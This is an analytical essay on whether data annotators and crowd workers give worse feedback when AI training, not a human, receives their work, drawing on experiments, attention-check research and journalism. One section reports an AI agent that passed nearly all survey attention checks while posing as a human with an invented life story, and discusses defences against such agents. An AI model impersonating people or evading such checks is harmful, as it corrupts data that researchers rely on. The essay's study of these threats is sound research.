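In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk to look for planets in graphs of stars' brightness. A planet causes a small dip when it passes in front of its star, and the researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs to measure accuracy. They paid workers for each graph, for each dip they marked, or for their time. Total pay was about the same under each scheme, but the quality of the work and the time it took differed significantly.

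None of these payments depended on accuracy, so the researchers set rules to block obvious ways of earning money without looking for planets. Workers had to spend at least 5 seconds on each graph, could mark no more than 8 dips in it, and had to leave the task after 3 minutes of inactivity. With the right payment scheme, they were about as accurate as unpaid volunteers who had examined the same graphs for a science project, and possibly faster.

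When Mao and colleagues asked people why they had stopped, a sizeable share said they were worried about the quality of their work. Accuracy didn't affect their earnings in the experiment, but employers on Mechanical Turk can reject work, and rejections damage a worker's record. These workers may have felt accountable to future employers on the site, whether or not anyone would look at their graphs. Some may also have disliked doing a bad job.

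The paper's summary of earlier trials suggests that higher pay alone can't replace some kind of check on the work. Mason and Watts in 2009, and Rogstadius and colleagues later, found that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. Harris found in 2011 that rewards and penalties tied to performance did improve quality. An employer can use these only if it can recognise good work, which is easier with gold questions, whose answers are already known, than with two cover letters that reasonable people might rank either way.

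### Assessing one's own work

Feedback on written work can come without a bonus or a penalty. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012), Steven Dow and colleagues asked online workers to write reviews of six products they owned. One group received no immediate feedback, as was normal for such work. A second group assessed each of their own reviews, and a third received assessments from an expert.

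People who assessed their own reviews wrote better ones overall than people who got no feedback, and they improved as they went along. Expert assessment had the same benefits and also led people to revise their work more.

Self-assessment helped even though no expert replied to the workers. If annotators take less care because nobody seems to be reading, asking them to check their own explanations might restore some of that care at almost no cost. However, the workers may have assumed that the employer would read their assessments, and so still felt accountable to someone. They may also have learned from the assessment form what a good review should contain.

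If that last explanation is right, the method would be less useful for simple comparisons. A person who writes a review can go back and add a missing detail, but a person who has clicked on letter A can only reread the letters and perhaps change the choice. If asked to assess themselves after every click, people would soon answer without thinking. The closest equivalents to a written review in AI training are written criticism, rubrics and model answers.

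No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied whether people who compare chatbot answers must justify their choices. For now, the case for reviewing preference labels rests on studies in which people rated employees, argued about politics or wrote about their own possessions.

### The person between the annotator and the model

Annotators don't have to justify their labels to a reward model. Training changes the model's scores in the same way whether or not an annotator had good reasons for a label. If the model were the annotator's only audience, it would meet hardly any of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions.

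But on some projects, including OpenAI's, other contractors review the work first. An annotator on such a project may be more accountable than a customer who fills in a satisfaction survey for a human manager, because the manager won't ask the customer to explain the rating. The experiments on accountability give more reason to expect effects from having the work checked than from who or what uses it.

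A company wouldn't have to review everything. Suppose that an annotator labels 200 pairs a day, and that a reviewer picks 2% of labels at random and asks for the reasons behind them. The chance that the reviewer picks at least one label that day is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

Annotators who are almost certain they will have to explain a choice, but don't know which one, have a reason to read every pair. They would need to know about the reviews beforehand, because a surprise request for reasons would mostly produce excuses.

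It also has to be clear who will check the work. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that people in schools may feel less answerable for a decision if the rules don't establish who checks it. An annotator told only that "the client" will receive the data might imagine a strict reviewer or none at all, and work accordingly. If language models take over the checking, annotators might also stop feeling that anyone is judging them, as some people did when they reported coin tosses to a machine.

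Respect for the reviewer may be the hardest condition to meet. A doctor who writes rubrics will probably prepare more carefully for questions from another doctor than from a contractor who has no medical training and two minutes for each submission. If the reviewer can't tell a good reason from a bad one, the doctor only has to learn which kinds of answer the reviewer accepts.

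## Attention checks and measurements of careless work

A company that can't afford to review every label can plant test items to find out which workers are paying attention. Survey researchers have used such checks for decades, mostly on students and on people paid to answer online surveys. They have found that carelessness is common and that some groups are far more careless than others. We can learn much less from the checks about why people are careless, because nearly everyone who took them was working for the same kind of recipient, a researcher.

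### What each measure misses

The simplest attention check, an instructed-response item, tells people which answer to give. In *Instructional manipulation checks*, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) told more than 1,000 undergraduates to click a small blue circle at the bottom of the screen and ignore a scale numbered from 1 to 9. About 7% clicked the scale, although no question went with it. A harder version, the instructional manipulation check, hides the instruction in a long paragraph above an ordinary-looking question. People who skip the paragraph answer the question and fail the check.

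These checks sometimes pass careless people and fail careful ones. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, cite a study in which about 15% of respondents gave incoherent answers, and roughly one in eight of those respondents (around 2% of the whole sample) still passed the checks. In another study, some participants answered the statement "All my friends are aliens" with a thoughtful reply about life on other planets, which showed that they had read it even though they hadn't given the expected answer.

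Gold questions test the work itself, for example with two cover letters of which one is worse in every respect. Suppose an annotator guesses on 30% of items and is right on the rest. With two options, half of the guesses are right by luck, so the chance of passing one gold question is

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

The chance of passing ten in a row is 0.85^10, or about 20%. One in five such annotators would look perfect.

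Showing annotators the same pair twice tests their self-consistency, and the test is more informative if the letters labelling the two responses are swapped the second time. The table shows how five hypothetical annotators would do on pairs with a clear right answer.

| Annotator | Passes one gold question | Passes ten in a row | Picks the same letter again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything but slips on 5% of items | 95% | 60% | 91% |
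| Guesses on 30% of items | 85% | 20% | 75% |
| Guesses on every item | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Always picks the letter on the left | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Uses a chatbot that is right 98% of the time | 98% | 82% | 96% or more |

A company that dismissed everyone who missed one question in ten would lose 40% of the careful annotators and keep most of those who had a chatbot do the work.

Counting passes is fairer than demanding a perfect score. On two-option items, the share that an annotator judges with care is estimated as twice the pass rate minus one, so a pass rate of 85% implies 70%. But with ten questions, the margin of error on that estimate is more than 40 percentage points either way, and with 100 questions it is still about 14 points. Gold pairs also tend to be easy, since the company has to be sure of the answer. Someone who reads just enough to spot a terrible letter can pass them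 all and still guess whenever the choice is close.

Response times are easy to collect. Douglas and colleagues cite evidence that survey answers are worse when people spend less than a second on each item. A minimum time per item catches people who click as fast as they can, but not those who leave the page open while they do something else. Unusual response times are also easy to misread. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers who had suspected bots because of unusual response times accepted a critic's argument that the timing wasn't enough to show that bots had entered their data.

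### When careful people disagree

Researchers often judge the quality of labels by how much annotators agree with one another. This works if every item has a right answer. On matters of taste, careful annotators can disagree, and researchers can easily mistake their disagreement for carelessness.

Let p be the share of careful readers who prefer letter A, and η the attentive share. If inattentive annotators toss a coin, the chance that two annotators agree is

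agreement = ½ + ½ × [η × (2p − 1)]²

Suppose everyone reads both letters carefully and 73% prefer A. Two annotators will agree 61% of the time. They will also agree 61% of the time if every careful reader would prefer A but annotators read only 46% of items carefully and choose at random on the rest. Collecting more labels from new people wouldn't help the company tell the two groups apart, because both would split 73 to 27.

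Showing the same people the pair again would help distinguish careful readers from careless ones. Careful readers with a settled preference would choose the same letter, while the careless group would contradict themselves about 39% of the time. Careful people who find the letters equally good may also change their answers, so the test works best on pairs that individuals feel strongly about. A company that relied on agreement alone and removed annotators who often disagreed with the majority would discard the honest opinions of 27% of its readers.

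*Bias in the Loop* points out that agreement can also rise when annotators all see the same AI suggestion, because they may all accept the same mistake.

### Students and online workers

Oppenheimer and colleagues gave a hidden-instruction check on paper to three groups, mostly Stanford undergraduates. Of 336 students considering a major or minor in psychology, 17.5% failed, compared with 28.7% of 87 people with no such plans. A third group of 57 also had no such plans but filled in the forms under supervision, and 14.0% of them failed.

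This is about as close as research on attention checks has come to varying the audience. Supervision appears to have halved the failure rate, but the samples were small, and the true reduction could be between about 2 and 28 percentage points. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and only the unsupervised group without an interest in psychology included visiting high-school students. A supervisor in the room also differs from someone who reads the work later.

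In a further study, 213 students at New York University said how much they would pay for a can of soda on a hot beach. Some read that it would come from a fancy resort, others from a run-down grocery store. Among the 46% who later failed the check, prices varied widely and showed no clear effect of the seller. Those who passed would pay $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. With everyone included, the difference disappeared, so careless answers had hidden a real preference. Students who passed and students who failed rated their own motivation almost identically, which suggests that a company can't find its careless annotators by asking them how hard they are trying.

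Next, the researchers put the check first and made another 144 students repeat it until they passed. On the first attempt, 35% failed. But these students were able to answer carefully once they had been forced to read the instructions, and they too would pay more at the resort ($3.23 compared with $2.13).

In late 2013, psychologists gave a hidden-instruction check to 396 Mechanical Turk workers with good records and to 85 students who took the survey online. The pass rate was 95% for the workers and 39% for the students, although many researchers had worried that online workers, whom nobody supervises, would be less attentive than students. In another group of workers, 96% passed a new version of the check, compared with 26% of students, so the workers had not just memorised a familiar trick. Some employers on the site had made pay depend on passing such checks, which gave workers, unlike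 the students, a reason to read instructions.

But when the psychologists moved the instruction into a short introduction to routine questions about the participants, only 25.5% of workers and 2.2% of students passed. Workers may have learned to read closely where researchers usually hide such instructions. A pass rate depends on the check as much as on the people who take it, so a figure from one project can't serve as a benchmark for another.

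Mechanical Turk's good results did not last. In *Online panels in social science research*, published in 2019, 90% of Mechanical Turk workers who passed an initial screening also passed all four attention checks, compared with 78% of those from a rival panel. By 2023, Douglas and colleagues had found that people on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers than people on Mechanical Turk. Participants on all three sites earned $0.96 for the survey, but after fees and unusable answers, each good respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on Mechanical Turk. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* found a similar gap. Participants passed an average of 2.79 out of three checks on Prolific and 2.28 on Mechanical Turk.

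Differences this large, at the same pay and for the same kind of recipient, could easily hide an effect of who or what receives the work. If one company used Prolific to collect feedback for human editors and another used Mechanical Turk to collect training data, the training data would probably be worse, whatever the workers knew about its use.

### Errors that take work to fix

Someone checking another person's or a machine's answers can also save effort by simply approving them. The workers in *Bias in the Loop* checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong. Each worker compared ten figures with the source tables and marked each one correct or incorrect.

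Half of the workers, chosen at random, had to type the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect, while the others only had to click. The experiment also varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of workers would earn a bonus of £0.75. Neither the early errors nor the bonus had a clear effect on the quality of the work.

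Having to type in the right figure made workers mark fewer suggestions as incorrect, so they left more errors in place but also rejected fewer figures that were right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the raw data (68% compared with 66%) and about the same after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and attitudes.

The extra work pushed answers in one direction instead of making them more random. An annotation form could accidentally have the same effect. If annotators have to write an explanation whenever they call a cover letter dishonest, but not when they call it honest, some will label a letter honest even though it lists an invented job. Their labels would then partly reflect reluctance to write the explanation, not just their opinion of the letter. *Bias in the Loop* recommends having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones that the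 first group flags, so that nobody creates more work for themselves by finding an error.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes were less accurate, mainly because they accepted more wrong suggestions. The researchers call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but they lacked this data for more than half of the workers, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways. The result still suggests that annotators' opinions of a machine can affect how carefully they check its work, even when the questions have right answers.

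The experiment also shows that gold questions can make ignorance look like carelessness. Workers caught 82% of the suggestions with misspelled or made-up figures, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules. On one table that required specialist knowledge, only 21% gave the right answer, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. If that table were used as a gold question, the estimated share of attentive workers would be −58%.

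### Workers who ask a chatbot

Annotators can also use AI tools on their own initiative. The first well-known estimate of how often they do came in June 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, then checked the 46 summaries with a program trained to recognise ChatGPT's. It flagged between 33% and 46% of them, depending on the confidence threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could have been as low as 20% or as high as 61%.

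The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third had used AI (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). In both studies, many workers used a chatbot even though the instructions asked them to write as if they were informing another person and warned that the researchers would read some of the summaries. Neither study had a group that wrote for a machine, so we don't know whether such a group would have used chatbots more.

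The researchers then tried to discourage the practice, with 720 new participants in nine groups. Directly asking people not to use AI and showing the text as an image they could not copy cut the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%. A gentler request for a summary in their own words made no clear difference. Of 31 workers who gave themselves away by finishing impossibly fast or pasting in traces of ChatGPT's website, only 11 admitted using it. Annotators have even more reason to deny it, since vendors have dismissed contractors for using AI.

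The chatbot summaries kept more of the abstracts' important keywords than summaries that seemed to be human (40.1% compared with 31.2%), but they were much more similar to one another. Asking people directly not to use AI appeared to make the human summaries worse, as they kept fewer keywords. A company that measures only quality might therefore conclude that a ban on AI had made its workers careless.

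More recent estimates vary with what researchers count. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them, and they outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, report a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some of them may have been translating the instructions. Others submitted text apparently written by a chatbot, about not experiencing confusion "in the same way humans do".

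### Software that passes the checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete a survey by itself, whereas people who consult a chatbot still have to open the survey and submit the answers. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks and kept its answers consistent with an invented life story. Passing a check is therefore no longer good evidence that the respondent is human or is paying attention.

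Whether many such agents are in use is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that an agent can complete one survey much more easily than it can maintain an account on a site that monitors its members' identities, devices and past behaviour. They also object that Westwood did not release the agent's code. A preprint from the same year, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less elsewhere. Even the agents on Mechanical Turk looked more like older bots than modern AI. Differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform mattered several times as much as the agents did.

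Prolific funded that preprint and built its detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, and two of the critics who replied to Westwood have worked for or advised the company. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test Prolific's tool, but the critics can't examine Westwood's software either.

The newest estimate comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at several universities who published their materials. They first tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five tests that nearly all the people passed and many of the agents failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, 19.6% on Qualtrics and 41.0%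 on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026. The Prolific figure was not clearly higher than the in-person figure. Some of those who failed were probably humans who had pasted in text, which may be why these rates are higher than the preprint's.

One agent passed the tests every time, but its designer knew exactly what they were and could practise on them. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that few people could profit from it. Annotation can pay much better than surveys, though. One contributor to Outlier earned $35 an hour, more than twice the agent's running cost of about $17 an hour, so a well-paid annotator who knew a project's checks could afford such an agent.

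Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests so that nobody can design an agent to pass them. Rilla and colleagues list other defences, such as blocking copy and paste, planting instructions that only software can see, and interviewing people live on video. All have drawbacks, including loss of privacy and agents that learn to ignore the planted instructions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, adds that nobody has independently tested the platforms' own defences against determined opponents.

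Preference labels are especially hard to protect. The most effective of Zhang and colleagues' tests analysed how people typed, but an annotator who compares two cover letters may only click once. If the annotator photographs the letters and asks a chatbot on a phone which is better before clicking, the computer records only human behaviour.

### Using checks to study the audience

A failure rate of 20% could come from boredom, low pay, confusing instructions or a belief that nobody will read the work. Randomly assigning people to give feedback to either editors or an algorithm, and comparing how often each group fails gold questions, would show whether a machine audience makes people careless.

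This would be feasible. Suppose annotators working for editors pass 85% of two-option gold questions, and those working for an algorithm pass 82%. The attentive share would then be 70% in the first group and 64% in the second. Researchers would need about 2,400 gold answers per group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, which a hundred people per group could supply by answering 24 questions each. The researchers should recruit somewhat more people than that, because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

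The harder problem is that annotators who thought only an algorithm would see their labels may notice an obvious trick question and conclude that a person is judging them. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, note that earlier research found people more attentive and systematic after meeting such a check. As their title indicates, though, the checks did not weaken some well-known effects of how a survey presents its questions. Still, if a check makes both groups read more carefully, it could hide the difference researchers are looking for.

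People would be less likely to notice gold pairs that look like ordinary work, and the researchers could save any obvious check for the end, as Oppenheimer and colleagues did in their first soda experiment. That would show how people behave when they feel unobserved. But annotators on commercial projects often know that the company tests them, so carelessness that appears without obvious checks might not appear on the job. The researchers could tell half of each group in advance that the work contains gold pairs, to see whether the warning is enough to remove the carelessness.

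## Reports from annotators and from people whose work became training data

Gold questions can show that an annotator is guessing, but finding out why requires asking the annotator. Journalists and campaigners have asked annotators how they work, and economists have studied photographers and office workers who learned that their work might train AI. Some annotators admit to giving bad feedback, and at least one did it to harm the models. Their accounts don't show how common this is, and most don't show whether they would have worked more carefully for a human reader.

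### Chatbots, guesses and sabotage

In September 2026, Cox spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. We can't calculate a rate from this, because a colleague might describe fifty people as "tons" even though they would be only 1% of a group of five thousand.

Contractors who check other people's submissions get written instructions on how to catch AI use. The instructions forbid detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, and forbid the reviewers to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers are supposed to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of relying on one clue, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots or very fast work. Some people write or work like that without AI, so vendors may well have dismissed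 a few innocent contractors. They may well also have missed others who edited a chatbot's answer.

Reviewers also have to keep their reasons for suspecting AI use to themselves. This stops cheats from learning what to hide, but it also means honest contractors can't answer the accusation. Accountability seems to help most when people respect the person they answer to, so contractors who think a reviewer is arbitrary may not work harder for that reviewer.

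Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that it hires experts for their judgement, that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society. Someone who writes product descriptions for a shop could have the same complaint. Many of the online workers in Veselovsky and colleagues' studies used chatbots to write summaries that researchers might read, so this contractor might have used AI even if they had expected a human reader.

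A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, because they wanted to sabotage the training. At first they had felt guilty about doing this kind of work. They weren't sure their choices made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

This is one anonymous account, and it doesn't show how many others do the same. But it is the clearest first-hand evidence that people can give worse feedback because they know a machine will use it, since someone who objects to AI has no reason to mislead a human editor who wants to know which cover letter reads better.

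The contractor's doubt about making a difference resembles the loss of responsibility that Klockmann and colleagues studied, except that it could also discourage deliberately bad feedback. A bored annotator can use it as an excuse to skim, since nobody will notice, but a saboteur should see little reason to take a risk to spoil a model that will hardly change. The fourth contractor kept choosing at random anyway, perhaps because it also saved effort.

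Such crude sabotage should be easy to catch. An annotator who flipped a coin on half of the items and deliberately chose the worse answer on the rest would pass only 25% of two-option gold questions, compared with 50% for someone who guessed every time. The contractor may have answered honestly on most days, recognised the gold questions, or worked on projects that had none.

### Half the time for the same task

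Other annotators wanted to do the job properly and felt they couldn't. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints an investigation by journalist Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former raters of Google's AI products. They worked for a contractor, GlobalLogic, which started general raters at $16 an hour and specialists at $21.

One rater had enjoyed learning how Google built its Gemini models and helping them give answers that sounded more human. Six months into the job, her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes longer. She began to question the quality of her own work and the reliability of the AI.

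She was rating the same company's chatbot before and after the change, so she can't have lost confidence because her work was going to a machine. Nobody measured whether her ratings got worse, but halving the time for a fact-check would probably make the work worse whether a person or a machine used it.

Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who worked on a Google shopping search product, was told at first that quality mattered more than quantity. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. She pictured someone who had just been diagnosed sitting in a car and searching for the information she was editing.

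Her story suggests that annotators can have a person in mind even when they know their work will go to a machine. She knew that an AI product would use what she entered, and she still imagined in detail the cancer patient it might affect. But a cancer patient is easier to picture than someone who wants a cover letter, and caring about the patient didn't give her more time or medical training.

Some raters had a human audience in each other. GlobalLogic had several people rate the same answers, and those who disagreed had to discuss their ratings until they agreed. One rater said that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of labour, told Bansal that such discussions can improve accuracy but that people with more motivation or cultural capital may sway the result. When that happens, two matching labels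 may reflect only one person's opinion, so the agreed rating looks more reliable than it is.

It isn't clear that a model learned from these ratings. Google said that they were one of many measures of how well its systems worked and did not directly affect its algorithms or models. One rater told Bansal that she had no idea where her work was going or what it was for. If people's beliefs about the recipient affect their work, her uncertainty matters more than what Google did with the ratings.

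The article doesn't explain how Bansal found the ten raters, all of whom had become disillusioned. If 70% of GlobalLogic's raters felt that way, ten picked at random would all be disillusioned less than 3% of the time. Either nearly all the raters were unhappy, or unhappy raters were more willing to talk to a journalist.

### Paid until the timer runs out

Two larger investigations found similar time pressure. Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* and interviewed over 50 who had contracts with Outlier or its competitors. Nearly all of them wrote prompts for chatbots or evaluated the answers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US workers and conducted 15 long interviews.

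Outsiders have no list of annotators to sample randomly, and workers with a grievance have more reason to respond. The investigations are therefore better evidence of how the work is organised than of how many annotators are unhappy.

Several of AlgorithmWatch's interviewees described a pay system that penalizes careful work. Outlier contractors who exceed the time limit can continue at a lower rate, but on some projects they get nothing for the task if they still haven't finished after a further period. One teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document, fixed one of two problems the software had flagged, and couldn't find the other before time ran out.

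As an invented example, suppose a task has a limit of one hour at $15, followed by half an hour at half pay. An annotator who skims can finish within the hour and earn $15. An annotator who checks every claim needs the full 90 minutes and earns $18.75, or $12.50 an hour. If the careful annotator fails to finish one task in five and loses the pay for it, their average falls to $10 an hour. Any system of this kind rewards skimming, whether an editor or a reward model uses the answers.

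Waiting for work adds to the pressure. Two-thirds of the workers in the AWU-CWA survey spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. An Outlier contractor in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that some people stayed up all night to grab tasks. Annotators who stay up late for work are likely to be tired, and they have good reason to finish quickly so they can take another task before none are left.

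Some people like the job. An annotator in Indonesia called it "my passion" and complained only that no project was available that month. Other contractors, particularly those caring for children or elderly relatives, valued choosing when and how long they worked. Valuing flexible hours doesn't necessarily make someone more careful, but these workers risk losing work they value if a reviewer catches them guessing.

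### Photographers who uploaded less

People who never applied for annotation jobs can find that their work has become training data. Their reactions are useful evidence because, unlike annotators, they were already producing work for people.

In the summer of 2020, Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures that anyone can use for free, released 25,000 of its images for AI research, including commercial research. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,298 photographers whose images were in the release with 3,754 whose images had been eligible but were left out. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. If they would have continued to do so without it, any later difference between them was due to the release.

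Photographers in the dataset went on to upload about 37% fewer new images than the comparison group would suggest. They were also more likely to close their accounts, but only by about 0.8 percentage points. Most of the decline therefore came from people who stayed on the site and uploaded less.

The decline grew after August 2022, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became widely available, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the business school of one of the researchers. Photographers whose images were in the dataset had already contributed to AI training for two years by then. The difference afterward seems to be that they could see what such systems could do. This fits Treiman and colleagues' finding that people who agreed to AI training without reading about it played much as usual.

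Professional photographers reacted more strongly than casual ones, as did people with more images in the dataset. Photographers with images in the dataset were also three times as likely to join the site's paid service for keeping images out of AI training. This suggests that they were protecting their income or their control over their work, but nobody asked them for their reasons. Their posting on Instagram didn't clearly increase, so they don't seem to have just moved their pictures to another site.

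They also didn't rush to take down the images that Unsplash had released, which were, if anything, slightly more likely to stay up than others. Deleting them would have achieved little once other people had copies of the dataset.

The study comes closer than any interview to showing what happens when people's work has a machine audience as well as a human one, but it measured how much people contributed, not how carefully they worked. Peukert and colleagues estimate that the release made new images on the site about 4% less varied over three years and increased repetition by 2.5%. That would make the site less useful for training, even if the remaining photographers worked as carefully as before.

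Having a human audience may also have helped keep up the quality of the work that remained. A photographer who uploaded blurry pictures to spoil an AI's training data would look incompetent to everyone who visited their page. An annotator who picks the worse cover letter doesn't risk that embarrassment, because the public never sees the choice.

Annotators who object to training AI can also quit, and a developer may not notice if others replace them. If professional writers quit while people who don't mind formulaic prose stay, the chatbot would learn to write worse letters even if all the remaining annotators were careful and honest.

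### Employees who keep their expertise to themselves

Office workers are less free to stop producing training data, because employers can record them at work. Meta began collecting AI training data from its staff in April 2026, while it was cutting about a tenth of its workforce. The software tracked what employees typed, clicked and had on their screens. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition to cancel the programme or make it optional, and Meta had scaled it back by June.

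In *Training Your Replacement*, Gans and Landry (2026) use the episode to introduce an economic model of workers training an AI that will take over their job. In the model, a worker can neglect the job, do it in a way that helps the AI learn, or do it well while hindering the AI's learning. For example, a technician might fix a fault without recording the clue that revealed it, or a salesperson might deal with a difficult customer on a private phone.

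Employers normally discourage neglect by threatening to fire people, but that threat is weaker if the job is about to disappear. Suppose a job pays $500 a month more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Someone who expects to keep it for two years would lose $12,000 by being fired, while someone whose AI replacement will be ready in three months would lose only $1,500. The employer has to offer the second worker more to keep them cooperative. Gans and Landry find that a bonus for completing the training can do this, provided workers believe the company will pay it.

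The model doesn't show how often people obstruct training, but it describes a kind of bad feedback that checks would miss. A recruiter writing a rubric for cover letters could reward correct grammar and relevant experience but leave out the subtle signs that an applicant has invented a job. Every criterion would be right, and a reviewer without the recruiter's experience wouldn't know anything was missing.

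An updated version of Cullen and colleagues' experiment shows that some people will give up money to keep their data out of AI training. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes the new results from 971 people recruited through Prolific. As before, half of them watched a video about AI training, which this time mentioned their own survey responses. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus to share their past survey data. Of those who had watched the video, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others.

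With groups of that size, the true gap is probably between about 10 and 22 percentage points. The difference in people's willingness to let an AI learn from their answers was much smaller in the 2025 version, possibly because the newer video made the issue more personal.

Refusing to share old answers can't make those answers less honest. People who had seen the AI video were also less willing to take future surveys at their usual pay, but the quality of their feedback depends on how they would answer if they agreed. The researchers could test this by giving both groups the same follow-up survey and checking whether those who had heard about AI training wrote shorter explanations, contradicted themselves more often or left out things they had mentioned before.

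The 2025 draft comes a little closer to this, because Cullen and colleagues asked about knowledge that employers can't easily see. Among participants who had useful information about their work in personal emails or AI prompt histories, those who had learned about AI training were about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer. That is a small difference in what people said they would do, and most were probably thinking of their bosses as much as of an AI.

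### The "third of workers" who hide what they know

Reports circulated in September 2026 that more than a third of workers said they were hoarding expertise. Hoque (2026), in *More than a third of workers say they're hoarding expertise*, attributed this to fear of the AI agents that workers are being asked to train. Michelle (2026), in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, also linked it to fears that companies could use people's knowledge to train AI. Hoarding on this scale would be a serious problem for developers if it extended to the experts who train their systems.

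Hoque doesn't give a source for the number. It closely matches a result from an older survey by Adaptavist, a technology consultancy, of 4,000 office workers in the UK, the US, Germany and Canada. Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025) reports that 35% were holding back knowledge to protect their job security and 38% were reluctant to train others in their personal strengths. The outlet Information Age described the 35% as afraid that AI would replace their roles.

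If Adaptavist's survey is the source, the claim was exaggerated as it spread. Workers who withheld information from colleagues to protect their jobs were later described as workers who feared AI, and then as workers who feared the AI agents they were training. A salesperson who won't share contacts with a rival colleague fits the first description, even if they have never trained an AI.

Reports of employees "sabotaging" AI need similar caution. Fast Company Middle East cites a survey in which nearly one-third of workers said they were actively sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Fortune (2026) reports that 30% of those who admitted to sabotage blamed fear of losing their job to AI. If both figures come from the same survey, about one worker in ten admitted to sabotage and gave that reason.

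But much of this "sabotage" consisted of refusing to use AI tools, which adds no false labels to anyone's training data. Only a small part of the resistance in these surveys resembles what Cox's fourth contractor did, and neither figure measures that part separately.

### Which causes depend on the machine

Low pay, time pressure and boredom can make work worse whether a person or a machine will use it, but dislike of AI and fear of being replaced by it give people a reason to do worse work for a machine than they would for a person. Annotators describe all of these causes, often in the same job.

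Annotators' pay varies enormously. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan annotator in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task, and reports that Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI, pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI replied that it pays at least the local minimum wage. Bianet found experts who earn $150 an hour or more to train AI, although their projects can end without warning. If low pay were the main cause of bad feedback, these experts should be much more careful than Remotasks workers, but none of the reports compares the quality of their work.

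Content moderators' working conditions offer a rough comparison, because moderators decide which posts people see on social media and so have an immediate human audience. Yet moderators for Meta in Spain, Kenya and Ghana have sued the company over their conditions and psychological harm. So many of the annotators' complaints have more to do with how technology companies buy cheap labour than with whether a person or a machine receives their work.

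Boredom is harder to separate from the effects of working with a machine, because annotators spend much of their time reading chatbot text. In an experiment with more than 3,600 people in the United States and the Netherlands, described by Brookings, people found a task less meaningful and put in less effort when they thought AI had done the creative part. An annotator might lose interest for that reason even if a person were going to use the ratings. The same chatbot usually writes the text and learns from the ratings, but these two roles could affect the annotator differently.

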